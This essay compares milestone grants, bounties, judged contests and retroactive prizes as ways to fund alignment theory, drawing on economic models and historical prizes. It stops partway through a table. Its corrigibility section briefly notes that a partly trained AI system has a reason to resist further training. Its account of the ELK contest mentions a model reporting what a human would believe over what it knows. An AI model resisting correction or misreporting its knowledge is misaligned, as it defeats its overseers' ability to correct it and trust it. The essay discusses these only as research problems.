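# Prizes and Open-Problem Bounties as Alternatives to Milestone Grants in Alignment Theory

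## How milestone grants, bounties and prizes pay for theory

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Funders can pay for a proposed project in advance, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does through its Alignment Project, or pay for a result after someone produces it. Since 2017, a handful of donors and research groups have tried the second approach through contests, bounties and awards for finished papers.

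A funder who pays in advance must estimate whether a person or research programme will produce something valuable, and theoretical work gives the funder little to base that estimate on. Prizes seem to avoid this problem, though the funder may still have to make the same judgement when picking a problem or grading the entries.

### What alignment theorists produce

A year of theoretical work may produce a definition, a theorem, an impossibility proof, or an algorithm. Definitions matter most in agent foundations, because several of its central terms still have no agreed definition. This part of alignment theory seeks mathematical accounts of agents and their goals, beliefs and concepts.

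"Corrigibility" is such a word. Informally, it means an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Developers want it because an AI system achieves most goals better by continuing to pursue them, so a half-trained system has a reason to resist the rest of its training. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. A simplified version of the idea fits in one inequality. In a situation s, let O(s) be the actions that leave a proper update or shutdown possible, B(s) the actions that block it, and V(s, a) the value of action a by the lights of the goal. The goal is corrigible if, in every situation,

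max V(s, a) over a in O(s) ≥ max V(s, b) over b in B(s).

This is easy to write but hard to evaluate. An agent indifferent to everything satisfies the inequality because all its values tie, but such an agent is useless. Somebody also still has to specify which updates count as "proper", which takes a good deal of work.

Theorems bring a different difficulty, because the conjecture may turn out to be false. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that has also run two of the larger contests, works from a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. It concerns estimating a computation's average output on random inputs, which is usually done by running the computation on many such inputs and taking the mean. The conjecture is that there is always a "mechanistic" method, one that derives an estimate from the structure of the computation, that does at least as well. In *On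 cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) examined the stronger claim that a mechanistic method can always beat sampling by enough to keep the cumulative squared error finite. For sampling it is infinite, since the squared error after n samples shrinks like 1/n and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They found methods that keep it finite in several cases, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. They also report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. A funder who had paid in advance for a proof would have received a disproof and some special cases, and would have had to decide what those were worth.

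Algorithms are easier to test. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a way to estimate the average output of a randomly initialised neural network without running it. For wide networks the method is more accurate than sampling, which anyone can confirm by measuring the error. But these networks are untrained, and AIcrowd, the competition platform hosting ARC's 2026 contest on the problem, notes that the methods break down as networks grow deeper. The methods' value for safety depends on extending them to trained systems, a long task that nobody has yet completed.

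Early in a project, even the statement of the problem can be wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle through a first version that its author says "does not quite make sense". Researchers can also change their minds about what a definition should cover. In *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, Harms (2026) considers an agent that watches its principal, the person it answers to, die. Harms used to think the agent should finish any order in progress and shut down, but now thinks it more corrigible for the agent to stop acting and stay aware, since people can more easily correct a mistaken agent if it can still listen.

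### One project under four arrangements

A hypothetical mathematician, Nadia, wants to spend a year producing a formal definition of corrigibility, at a cost of $60,000. Her plan follows the usual order of mathematical work on corrigibility, which a researcher in the field described in a comment on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022). She will first express corrigibility, or a part of it, as a mathematical property, then construct an agent in enough detail to show that the property holds, perhaps only under certain assumptions. She will start from an inequality like the one above and hopes to finish with a lemma showing that if an agent satisfies the condition and builds a successor, the successor satisfies it too.

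In a **milestone grant**, the funder pays for a proposed project in advance or in instalments, and later payments depend on agreed signs of progress. Nadia chooses the question, although the funder may press her to change it. She receives $20,000 at the start, another $20,000 in month five if her definition gives the agreed answer in ten test cases, and the rest in month nine if she has either a proof of the lemma or a counterexample. The agreement also contains an exit criterion, a condition under which the funder stops supporting the project. Nadia's funding stops if, by month five, her definition still lets through the agent that is indifferent to everything. The funder judges the proposal first and then each milestone. If nothing comes of the work, the funder has lost between $20,000 and $60,000, and Nadia has lost time but has mostly been able to pay her rent.

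The test cases are the weak point. If the death of the principal were one of the ten, a funder with Harms's earlier view would have rejected a definition that matches Harms's current view.

Nadia has a fairly close real counterpart. Harms manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small philanthropic fund that began work in 2026. The fund gave $20,000 to Xuanyi Wang, a recent philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist, for an eight-week attempt to formalize corrigibility (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*). Harms called their first submission "pretty marginal" and steered them towards a better one, but was still unsure they could make headway.

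**A bounty on the lemma.** A bounty is a sum promised to whoever first solves a stated problem. Suppose the funder writes out the lemma from Nadia's plan exactly and promises $10,000 for a proof or a disproof. Anyone may try. A referee or a proof-checking program checks each answer, and the funder makes a single payment for the first correct one. Anyone who fails or finishes second is not paid, and if nobody succeeds, the funder keeps the $10,000.

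The lemma depends heavily on whether "blocking a correction" includes building a successor that resists correction. If it does, the lemma may be nearly automatic. Otherwise, an agent could satisfy the inequality and still hand its work to a successor that resists every change. Two funders who define the phrase differently could post the same English sentence and owe money for opposite answers. Someone must also write the definition before a funder can state the lemma, so the bounty pays only for the last part of Nadia's year, and the earlier months need another source of money.

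**A judged contest.** In a prize contest, judges or a score rank the entries received by a deadline. The organisers choose a broad question, such as how to define corrigibility, and Nadia sends in what she has by the closing date. The organisers of AI Alignment Awards ran a similar contest in 2022–23. Among other tasks, they invited people to define the shutdown problem more rigorously in about 500 words. When commenters objected to the subjective judging, the organisers replied that many core alignment problems were not yet formulated precisely enough for quantifiable grading.

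Organisers can publish a requirement for entries and still decide the awards themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this in its 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described, but the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* left the awards to ARC's discretion. Where the task allows it, organisers can rank entries mostly by a numerical score. In the 2026 estimation contest, ARC and AIcrowd rank programs mainly by their error, with an allowance for the compute they use, and reserve one prize for the entry that most advances ARC's research.

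Contests pay after the deadline, so Nadia and every other entrant fund their own work, while the organisers cover the cost of reading all the entries. The organisers may also end up awarding prizes to the best of a weak set of entries, unless they have kept the right to withhold the larger prizes, as the AI Alignment Awards organisers did.

A **retroactive prize** is an award for finished work, with no application and no problem set beforehand. Nadia picks her own question, supports herself for the year, and publishes. Later, a funder reads the paper, decides it was good, and sends her money. Hudson's paper on corrigible goals appeared in October 2025, but Harms missed it at the time. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, awarded it $14,000 as perhaps the clearest recent advance, though not a huge one. An author therefore risks both that the work fails and that it succeeds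 without the funder noticing, and bears the whole loss in either case. Even if Nadia were certain to win $14,000, it would cover less than a quarter of her costs.

An impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work, can shift that loss to an investor, who pays the researcher first and collects any later prize. If an investor buys the whole claim from Nadia for $60,000 and thinks she has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize, the prize must be $300,000 for the investor to break even on average. The investor therefore has to judge the work's prospects in advance, which the retroactive funder avoids doing.

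### The four judgements

Across these arrangements, a funder may have to judge which problem matters, who can solve it, whether an answer is correct, and whether a correct answer matters. These judgments require different knowledge, and a funder can get one right and another wrong, though people often group them together as "quality".

Experts disagree about which problems matter even within corrigibility. The researcher who commented on *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* thought the technical problem was mostly solved, pointed to several papers with proofs, and wanted essays on the policy problem of making companies use the methods. Harms (2026), in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, writes that to a first approximation nobody understands corrigibility, Harms included, and that formalizing it in mathematics is a promising line that almost no applicant proposed. A grantmaker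 has to take a side when choosing between proposals, and a bounty sponsor does so when writing down the problem. A retroactive funder takes a side later, after seeing the finished paper.

A funder awarding a grant has to judge which applicants can solve the problem. Harms found that an applicant's identity and record are often more informative than the application, but worried that relying on them favours people the field already knows. A funder can avoid this judgement by offering a bounty, a contest or a retroactive prize, because researchers then judge their own ability when they decide whether the problem is worth their time.

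The correctness of a lemma is often easy to check. Wang and Liu plan to verify their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. But this check can show only that the lemma follows from the definitions, not that the definition of corrigibility captures what people mean by the word. That definition is the main thing Nadia set out to produce.

Even a correct result on the right topic may be worth little, or may lead research in the wrong direction. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model a principal who trains an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's. The principal prescribes actions in some situations, and the agent's preferences shift in response, including in situations without training. In their model, a more corrigible agent is one with more flexible preferences. Flexibility benefits the principal when the principal knows the set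 of preferences the agent might end up with and that set includes full alignment. Otherwise it can do harm. The value of a correct theorem on making agents more flexible would therefore depend on an assumption about training that the proof does not address. Hudson's corrigibility is a different property, which concerns incentives to resist an update, so a result about one need not apply to the other.

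A funder that pays for results clearly doesn't have to decide who can solve a problem. How much this helps is uncertain, because the funder still has to choose the problem, check the answer and judge its importance. Together, these tasks may be easier than choosing a research programme to back in advance, or they may require the same speculative judgement at a different time.

The record for testing this is short. *Announcement AI Alignment Prize winners and next round*, by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reports the first round of the earliest prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported the second and third rounds, and the last in *Announcement AI Alignment Prize round 4 winners*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the ELK total, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* (2023) lists that contest's awards. ARC opened the 2026 estimation contest with *Announcing the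 ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) gives the larger prize pool.

| Year | Organiser | Task | Sum offered | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Mowshowitz and colleagues (AI Alignment Prize, four rounds) | Articles on AI alignment | $5,000 in round 1, $10,000 in round 2 | $60,000 over four rounds |
| 2022 | Alignment Research Center (ELK prize) | A training strategy for ELK that survives known counterexamples | $5,000–50,000 per proposal | $274,000 |
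| 2022–23 | AI Alignment Awards | Short proposals on the shutdown problem or on AI systems that learn unintended goals | Up to $100,000 per entry | Seven prizes of $5,000–16,000 and five of $1,000 |
| 2026 | Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd (White-Box Estimation Challenge) | A program that estimates a neural network's average activations within a computing budget | Over $150,000 | Results due 1 October 2026 |
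| 2026 | Harms (Corrigibility Research Fund) | None set; retroactive prizes for corrigibility research | Over $100,000 for the year | $75,000 by the end of September |

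## The case for paying only for results

Advocates of prizes say a major advantage is that the funder need not judge who can solve a problem. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that promotes challenge prizes, argues that a prize attracts unconventional innovators because it sets a clear objective without specifying a technical approach. Sponsors pay only for results, and competitors often invest several times the value of the prize. On this view, prizes are most useful where nobody is sure how to solve a problem or where established approaches have stalled. Both conditions are common in alignment theory.

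The standard example is the British government's 1714 offer of £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) recounts that two very different ideas emerged. One used the moon's position among the stars, and the other used a clock that could keep London time throughout a voyage. A grantmaker would have had to judge whether the astronomers or the clockmakers were more promising. The prize let both groups go ahead, and John Harrison's clocks worked.

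Paying for results also spares the funder from checking how researchers spend their time. Maurer and Scotchmer note that a sponsor who reimburses costs may end up paying for a trip to the beach presented as a research conference. Even an honest laboratory may be unable to say how much of its overhead belongs to one project. Under a bounty, researchers bear these costs themselves, so they want to keep them down.

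### Who holds the information

Economists have studied the choice between prizes and other incentives mainly as a question about information. Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, call it the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who knows what. In Wright's model, as Maurer and Scotchmer describe it, the competing researchers all have the same idea, each attempt may fail independently of the others, and only the sponsor is uninformed.

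Gallini and Scotchmer similarly compare funding methods by who knows a project's costs and value. If everyone knows both, the sponsor can pick the best projects and pay on delivery. If only the researchers know them, patents have an advantage, because inventors who expect to earn their income from sales will screen out bad investments themselves. A prize suits a sponsor who knows what a solution would be worth, or who defines its worth, as an army does when it orders equipment, even if the sponsor doesn't know who can produce the solution most cheaply. A research contract is more flexible than an open prize, since the sponsor can negotiate first and make the offer only to the most efficient firms, but negotiating costs money and requires some ability to tell which firms are efficient.

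Patents are of little use for alignment theory. Maurer and Scotchmer note that even if someone could patent the knowledge that DNA is a double helix, collecting a royalty on every use of it would be hard. A patent on a definition of corrigibility would have the same problem. This leaves prizes and payment in advance, and the choice between them depends largely on how well the funder can pick researchers.

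Suppose that 100 mathematicians could each attempt a conjecture, and that an attempt costs $40,000. One of them has an idea that gives her a 50% chance, while the other 99 have a 1% chance each. Each knows their own chance, but the funder cannot tell them apart. A grant to one of them at random gives the funder a 1.5% chance of a proof. A bounty of $80,000 attracts only the mathematician with the idea, since the others would be spending $40,000 for an expected $800. The funder then gets a 50% chance of a proof and pays $40,000 on average. The advantage shrinks if the funder is a good judge of mathematicians, or if the mathematicians are poor judges of themselves.

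There is some evidence that the right person to solve a problem can be hard to spot. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a research review written for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes an analysis of 166 scientific challenges on an online platform. People were more likely to solve a challenge if it was further from their own field. Those challenges came with a stated problem, but an outsider to alignment theory might first need months to learn what the problem is.

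Later work on prize design is less favourable to pure prizes. Gallini and Scotchmer distinguish deciding whether to undertake a project from delegating it to the right researchers at the right pace. A prize equal to the social value of the result works well when only one researcher is qualified. When several are qualified, an open prize cannot ensure that only the most efficient enter, and the best arrangement in theory combines fixed payments with prizes fitted to each researcher. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, model a sponsor who cannot verify research effort and does not know what it would cost each firm to implement the resulting idea. This sponsor also does best with a mixture, rewarding a sufficiently valuable idea with a cash prize and an advantage in winning the follow-up contract.

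### What a prize has to cover

A researcher who is indifferent to risk enters a competition only if the expected winnings at least cover the cost of trying. If the attempt costs c, the chance of winning is p and the prize is V, the condition is

p × V ≥ c, or V ≥ c / p.

An effort that costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of success needs a prize of $400,000, because the prize also has to pay for the nine failures that accompany each success on average. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about medicines. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association estimated that fewer than one in five drug development efforts succeed, so a scheme that rewards only successes must pay at least five times the average cost of an effort for each one. Researchers who dislike risk, or who have no savings to live on, would need more.

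A funder may want more than a 10% chance of a solution and so hope for several entrants. If n people try independently and each fails with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For ten people this is about 65%. But they must share the prize or race for it, so each entrant's chance of winning is a tenth of that, or about 6.5%. To keep all ten in the competition, the funder must offer $40,000 divided by this chance, which is about $614,000 using the unrounded probability.

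| Entrants | Chance of a solution | Each entrant's chance of winning | Prize needed | Combined cost of the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 9.5% | $421,000 | $80,000 |
| 5 | 41% | 8.2% | $488,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | $614,000 | $400,000 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.4% | $911,000 | $800,000 |

A funder with a 65% chance of paying a $614,000 prize would spend about $400,000 on average, the same as on ten grants of $40,000. In this simple model, a prize moves the risk from the funder to the researchers, and it saves money only if the people who enter are better than the ones the funder would have picked.

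The calculation also assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If all ten entrants use the same method, and it either works for everyone or for no one, the chance of a solution stays at 10% however many try. Each entrant's chance of winning falls to 1%, and the prize would have to be $4 million.

Duplicated effort wastes money even when the attempts are independent. In about a quarter of cases, two or more of the ten entrants would find a solution, and the funder needed only one. A grantmaker could avoid this by funding the researchers one at a time and stopping at the first success. The chance of a solution would still be 65% and the average cost would fall to about $260,000, but the wait would be much longer. The sponsor of an open prize can't control entry in this way. Maurer and Scotchmer give the example of a $100 prize and two firms that could each do the work, one for $60 and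 the other for $70. If both entered, each would expect $50, which is less than its costs, so only one can profitably enter, and nothing ensures that it will be the cheaper one.

A competition also gives entrants a reason to keep their partial results to themselves. Maurer and Scotchmer contrast this with publicly funded research on nuclear fusion. When the tokamak, a Soviet reactor design, performed well in the 1960s, other countries moved money towards it, and by 1972 they had built or begun at least seventeen. Private rivals might have hidden the evidence that it worked. If Nadia were racing for the bounty on her lemma and found that one approach could not work, she would do best to let her rivals keep trying it. Hiding such failures matters a good deal in theory, where a failed proof often shows researchers what they should assume in the next attempt.

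Some duplicated effort may be worthwhile. Kudymowa and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,000 software contests, which found that limiting the number of competitors made each one work harder but lowered the chance of an exceptionally good solution. More competitors improved the overall result when the problem was highly uncertain.

Prizes in alignment theory usually range from roughly $500 to $50,000, far less than those in the table. Nadia's time costs $60,000 a year. If she has a 10% chance of winning, a $50,000 prize justifies one month of her work, and a $500 prize justifies less than two hours. She would need an 80% chance of winning $50,000 to justify the full effort, which takes eight months and costs $40,000.

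Small prizes can still motivate work because an entrant only has to weigh the prize against the cost of the work that remains. A researcher who has already done most of it on a university salary may need only another week. If that week costs $1,150 and success is 80% likely, a prize of about $1,450 is enough. A few thousand dollars may also persuade people to write down an idea they already have, look for a counterexample, or spend a weekend finding out whether a problem suits them. It will not persuade a researcher to spend a year on a new definition unless someone else covers their salary or they want something besides the money.

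### What past prizes achieved

In practice, competitors often spend far more in total than the prize is worth, which should never happen in the simple model if entrants are risk-neutral. For example, 26 teams spent a combined total of over $100 million trying to win the $10 million X Prize for private suborbital spaceflight. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a large prize typically attracts spending of two to ten times its cash value, although they did not check the underlying figures and suspect that researchers have mostly studied successful prizes. Either the competitors overestimated their chances, or they expected to gain something besides the cash.

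The best historical test comes from English farming. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The society announced prizes a year ahead, and its engineers then tested the machines, running reapers on working farms and measuring the force needed to pull each plough. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries, and the society made 1,986 awards of money or medals. Its judges could withhold a prize. In 1877 they decided that none of the sheaf-binding machines deserved the gold medal, and a year later they awarded it to an improved model by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

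Prizes attracted entries. Over the century, doubling the prize money in a category of machinery was associated with about 7% more entries, and one additional medal with about 12% more. It is harder to establish whether the prizes led to new inventions, because the society may have offered them in fields that were already advancing. Brunt and colleagues therefore focused on 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, a gold medal with 12 to 16% more, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. They found no sign that inventors had just switched from other kinds of machinery to those with prizes.

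These results deserve some caution. The effect on patents was statistically indistinguishable from zero over the full century and over the period from 1853 to 1880, and the society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied. Brunt and colleagues also ran the analysis on only those patents whose owners paid to renew them, a sign that the patents had value. Medals again had an effect in the rotation years, but it weakened once the analysis accounted for prize money. Kudymowa and colleagues found no other study that established a causal effect of such prizes on inventive output, and they doubted that results for Victorian farm machinery apply to modern technology.

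The case studies are weaker evidence, even though advocates cite them more often. Harrison waited until 1773 for part of the longitude money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions, and nobody ever officially won the prize. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan counts longitude among several potentially misleading stories on which the debate relies. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan compared several thousand Royal Society of Arts awards with patent records and found that inventors of commercially valuable items usually bypassed the prizes and took out patents. A sponsor can therefore end up with entries from people who had no better option for their inventions. In alignment theory, the alternative to a prize is more likely to be a salary than a patent.

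Mathematics is closer to alignment theory than plough design is, and it has a long tradition of bounties. Paul Erdős offered money for solutions to open problems, from about $25 for easier ones to several thousand dollars for those he thought very hard. Endre Szemerédi won $1,000 for proving in 1975 that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Erdős joked that such prizes paid less than the minimum wage for the work involved, and some winners framed his cheques instead of cashing them. After Erdős died in 1996, Ronald Graham continued to pay the prizes, and in 2014 two groups of mathematicians earned $10,000 for a result on large gaps between prime numbers.

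In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. Over the next two decades mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted the proof online in 2002 and 2003. He had begun the work in the 1990s, before the prize existed, and he turned the money down in 2010, saying that Richard Hamilton, who had developed the main technique, deserved as much credit. The prize therefore cannot explain why Perelman started, and because it was for the final proof, it offered nothing for Hamilton's two decades of preparatory work.

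Neither example shows how much mathematics the bounties caused. Erdős chose problems that already interested him and his many collaborators, the Clay problems were famous long before the prizes were offered, and nobody has a comparison group of equally interesting problems without a reward. Still, the Erdős bounties are hard to explain as payment for labour. A cheque showed other mathematicians that the winner had solved a problem Erdős considered difficult, which may have helped the winner's career far more than $1,000 would.

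The entry condition can include such benefits. If R is the value of the recognition that comes with winning, and E is what a researcher gains from the attempt even without winning, such as a publishable partial result, the condition becomes

p × (V + R) + E ≥ c.

A researcher with a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 prize, for an attempt that costs $40,000, would enter if the recognition from winning were worth another $350,000, or if the attempt itself were worth $35,000. Valuing the recognition at $350,000 is not absurd for a young mathematician whose proof might lead to a permanent post.

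Recognition seems to have provided much of the incentive in English farming too. The society's cash prizes were only about a third of the price of a single machine, and manufacturers complained that even winning did not cover their expenses. (Kudymowa and colleagues instead report the prizes as a third of the cost of development.) Entries rose with the number of cash prizes but not with their average value. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors wanted the society's seal of quality, which they could show to buyers. Kudymowa and colleagues found mixed results across six studies of money and medals, but they lean towards prestige as the stronger incentive.

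An alignment funder may not be able to save money by awarding medals. The Royal Agricultural Society had a royal charter and shows that often drew 100,000 visitors, and its winners had machines to sell. A new fund would lack that reputation, and theorists have no product to sell. Prizes also need publicity, which is expensive. James English, who wrote a book on cultural prizes, estimated that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more to run, including publicity and administration. Alignment theory is a small enough field that publicizing a prize within it would be cheap, but its size also limits how much the recognition is worth outside it.

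### Problems that nobody has stated

The economic argument for prizes assumes that someone has identified the problem. Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish needs that a sponsor already knows about from scarce ideas, where nobody had identified the need until one person thought of the idea. A sponsor can post a prize and a performance standard in advance for a known need, but can only set the reward for a scarce idea afterwards, because there is no standard to post. Maurer and Scotchmer add that models like Wright's, in which everyone knows how spending turns into inventions, leave out scarce ideas.

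They also warn that the line between a known need and a scarce idea is fuzzy, since a need can be more or less specific. In 1879 the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a demonstration that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism were correct. The question was precise and scientifically important, and Heinrich Hertz eventually answered it, though long after the prize had expired. "Improve the efficiency of water power" is vaguer, but a judge can still measure the output of a turbine. "Define corrigibility" is also vague, and it gives a judge nothing comparable to measure. Nadia's lemma is a known need once her definition exists. The definition is closer to a scarce idea, because a good one might show that the funder had been asking for the wrong property.

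Even a precise problem can require the sponsor to use judgment. The Clay Institute pays only after a solution has been published and mathematicians have had two years to accept it. For most of its problems, a counterexample wins the full prize only if the institute's advisers decide that it effectively resolves the question. If a slightly altered version of the problem remains open, they may recommend a small award. A sponsor of alignment bounties would face this decision more often, since its conjectures are newer and more likely to need revision.

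A stricter criterion reduces this discretion, but it can miss what the sponsor wanted. In 1992 a group of American sponsors offered $30 million for a highly efficient refrigerator, on condition that the winner sell 250,000 by 1997. Whirlpool won the design contest but sold only 200,000 and received nothing. Hanson (1993) writes in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* that ordinary prizes must either reward specific accomplishments whose value the sponsor can foresee or give judges considerable flexibility, which can hide bias.

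A sponsor with imprecise criteria can promise to award the prize to someone. Maurer and Scotchmer explain that a sponsor who must give the prize away has no reason to choose anyone but the best entrant, so competitors need not fear that the sponsor will invent an excuse to keep the money. Early air races worked this way, but the best essay on corrigibility is harder to identify than the fastest aircraft in a race.

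Prizes must be larger when researchers doubt that the judges will recognise a good answer. A researcher with a 10% chance of solving a problem, and only an even chance that the judges will see a correct answer as valuable, has a 5% chance of being paid. The prize must then be $800,000 instead of $400,000 for the $40,000 effort to break even. Harms overlooked Hudson's paper on corrigible goals when it came out, which suggests that this risk is real even with a funder who is looking for exactly that kind of work.

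## The case for funding researchers in advance

A researcher who tries for a bounty has to pay rent before anyone knows whether the attempt will succeed. The entry condition in its simplest form ignores this, because it assumes people who care only about their average winnings. Most people mind losing their last $20,000 more than they would enjoy gaining another $20,000. Economists often model this by supposing that doubling one's wealth is worth the same at any level. Someone with savings W and an even chance of winning a prize V, after an attempt that costs c, should then enter only if

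(W − c) × (W − c + V) ≥ W².

Suppose Nadia has $80,000 in savings and an even chance of solving a problem in a year that costs her $60,000. A prize of $120,000 would let her break even on average, but she would need $300,000 to enter, because failure would leave her with only $20,000. A mathematician with $1 million and the same attitude to risk would enter for about $124,000. A $200,000 prize would therefore attract the richer mathematician but not Nadia, even if her chance of success were 55%. Open prizes are meant to attract people who know they have a good idea, but they also favour people who have savings or are already funded in advance through a salary.

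A funder can bear the risk more easily than a researcher because it can spread its money across projects. A foundation that backs twenty independent long shots will probably see at least one succeed, while each of the twenty researchers has only one attempt to rely on for income.

Even grant recipients can find it hard to wait for their money. After feedback on one of its grant programmes, UK AISI replaced payment on completion with monthly payments in arrears to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. Those recipients had an agreement that they would be paid if they did the work. Someone working towards a bounty also has to wait until the work is finished, but without that assurance.

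### Work that a funder cannot specify

Young theories often have no problem that a sponsor could post. Nadia's theory, for example, has none until she writes her definition. Economists have found the same difficulty in industrial research. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) cites Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's argument that the results of innovation are too unpredictable to write into a contract beforehand.

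One Alignment Project grant funds the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Part of their project concerns "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget things, which employers cannot do to human employees, and this may allow new ways of shaping its behaviour. The project may eventually produce theorems, but first someone has to decide what to model and which properties of memory matter. A sponsor would have to make those decisions before it could write the question for a bounty.

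A grant can fund research before the problem is clearly specified, but a project too vague for a bounty is also hard to assess halfway through.

### Why early failure should not end the work

Researchers who explore a new approach usually fail at first. Manso models how to pay them so that they explore anyway. His model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each, the researcher can use a familiar method, try a new one, or do no real work. The funder sees the results but not the method. The new method is less likely to work at first, but an early success reveals that it is better than the familiar one.

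Say the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40% chance at first, which rises to 80% if it succeeds in the first period. A researcher who tries it and fails goes back to the familiar method. The expected numbers of successes are

familiar method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

new method first: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02.

Exploring is slightly better. Now suppose the funder ends the project after a failure in the first period:

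familiar method: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

new method: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the work is little burden to the researcher and the funder pays a fixed sum per success, the researcher will try the new method when funding is guaranteed for both periods and stay with the familiar one when it is not. The threat of termination makes the safer method more attractive, even though the funder would prefer the new one.

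Manso also derives the cheapest contract that makes the researcher explore. Suppose working costs the researcher $10,000 per period with either method, and a researcher who does no work still has a 25% chance of appearing to succeed. With the probabilities above, the contract pays nothing at the end of the first period. At the end of the second, it pays about $66,700 for two successes and $40,000 for a failure followed by a success, but nothing for a success followed by a failure. Paying for an early success would encourage the familiar method, which is more likely to produce one. When the new method is especially likely to fail at first and the researcher is strongly tempted by the familiar one, the best contract also pays for early failure.

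Two further results are relevant to grants. The first is that a series of short contracts cannot encourage exploration as well as one long contract, and cannot encourage it at all if the new method is burdensome enough for the researcher. The second is that the funder should share what it knows about how the work is going, because the researcher needs that information to decide whether to switch methods. A bounty sponsor normally shares no such information before someone submits an answer.

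The model supports grants over prizes less clearly than these results suggest. A bounty sponsor ignores early failures too, and in the example the best contract pays only at the end. Manso's results count mainly against judging researchers early. They support grants once we account for researchers' limited savings, because a researcher who runs out of money after a failed first attempt has to stop, just as if a funder had terminated the project. The threat of termination is also useful in the model because it discourages researchers from doing nothing. The model assumes that everyone can recognise a success when it happens, which is often untrue when the result is a new definition.

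Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory by asking people to run a simulated lemonade stand. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all their profits, and some a share of only the later profits, so early losses did not reduce their pay. The last group explored more and was more likely to discover a better business strategy. The fixed wage is the closest of the three to an unconditional grant, and it did worse than the scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success.

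### Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The best evidence from real science is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two ways of funding similar American biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, appoints people for five years and lets them choose their projects. It is usually lenient at the first review, and if it drops someone, it phases out their funding over two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, typically funds a specified project for three to five years, and the money stops if a renewal application fails.

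Hughes investigators are already exceptional when the institute appoints them, so comparing them with ordinary scientists would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

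The Hughes investigators' output rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 96%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjustment for the papers' age, and their topics changed more. If the institute had only picked scientists who were about to become more successful, one would expect more highly cited papers but not more poorly cited ones, so the pattern is consistent with the investigators taking larger risks.

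Some of the difference may still come from selection, because the institute's reviewers could have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. Hughes appointments also bring more money and prestige, and the prestige may itself attract citations. The comparison cannot separate these effects from that of the institute's patience. It also compares two kinds of advance funding and includes no group that worked for prizes. It therefore supports patient grants over strict ones for researchers whom funders have already chosen with great care, and few alignment theorists have a record comparable to a Hughes investigator's.

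### Milestones for a theory grant

A funder of theory cannot just wait ten years, because some projects are hopeless and some researchers stop working. Funders use milestones and exit criteria to try to identify these cases without penalizing the failures that exploration involves. How well this works depends largely on how the milestones and criteria are worded.

| Milestone | What earns the payment | Main weakness |
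|---|---|---|
| Two papers published | Acceptance by a journal or conference | Rewards safe topics, and depends on reviewers' schedules |
| Prove the lemma by month nine | A proof | A counterexample earns nothing |
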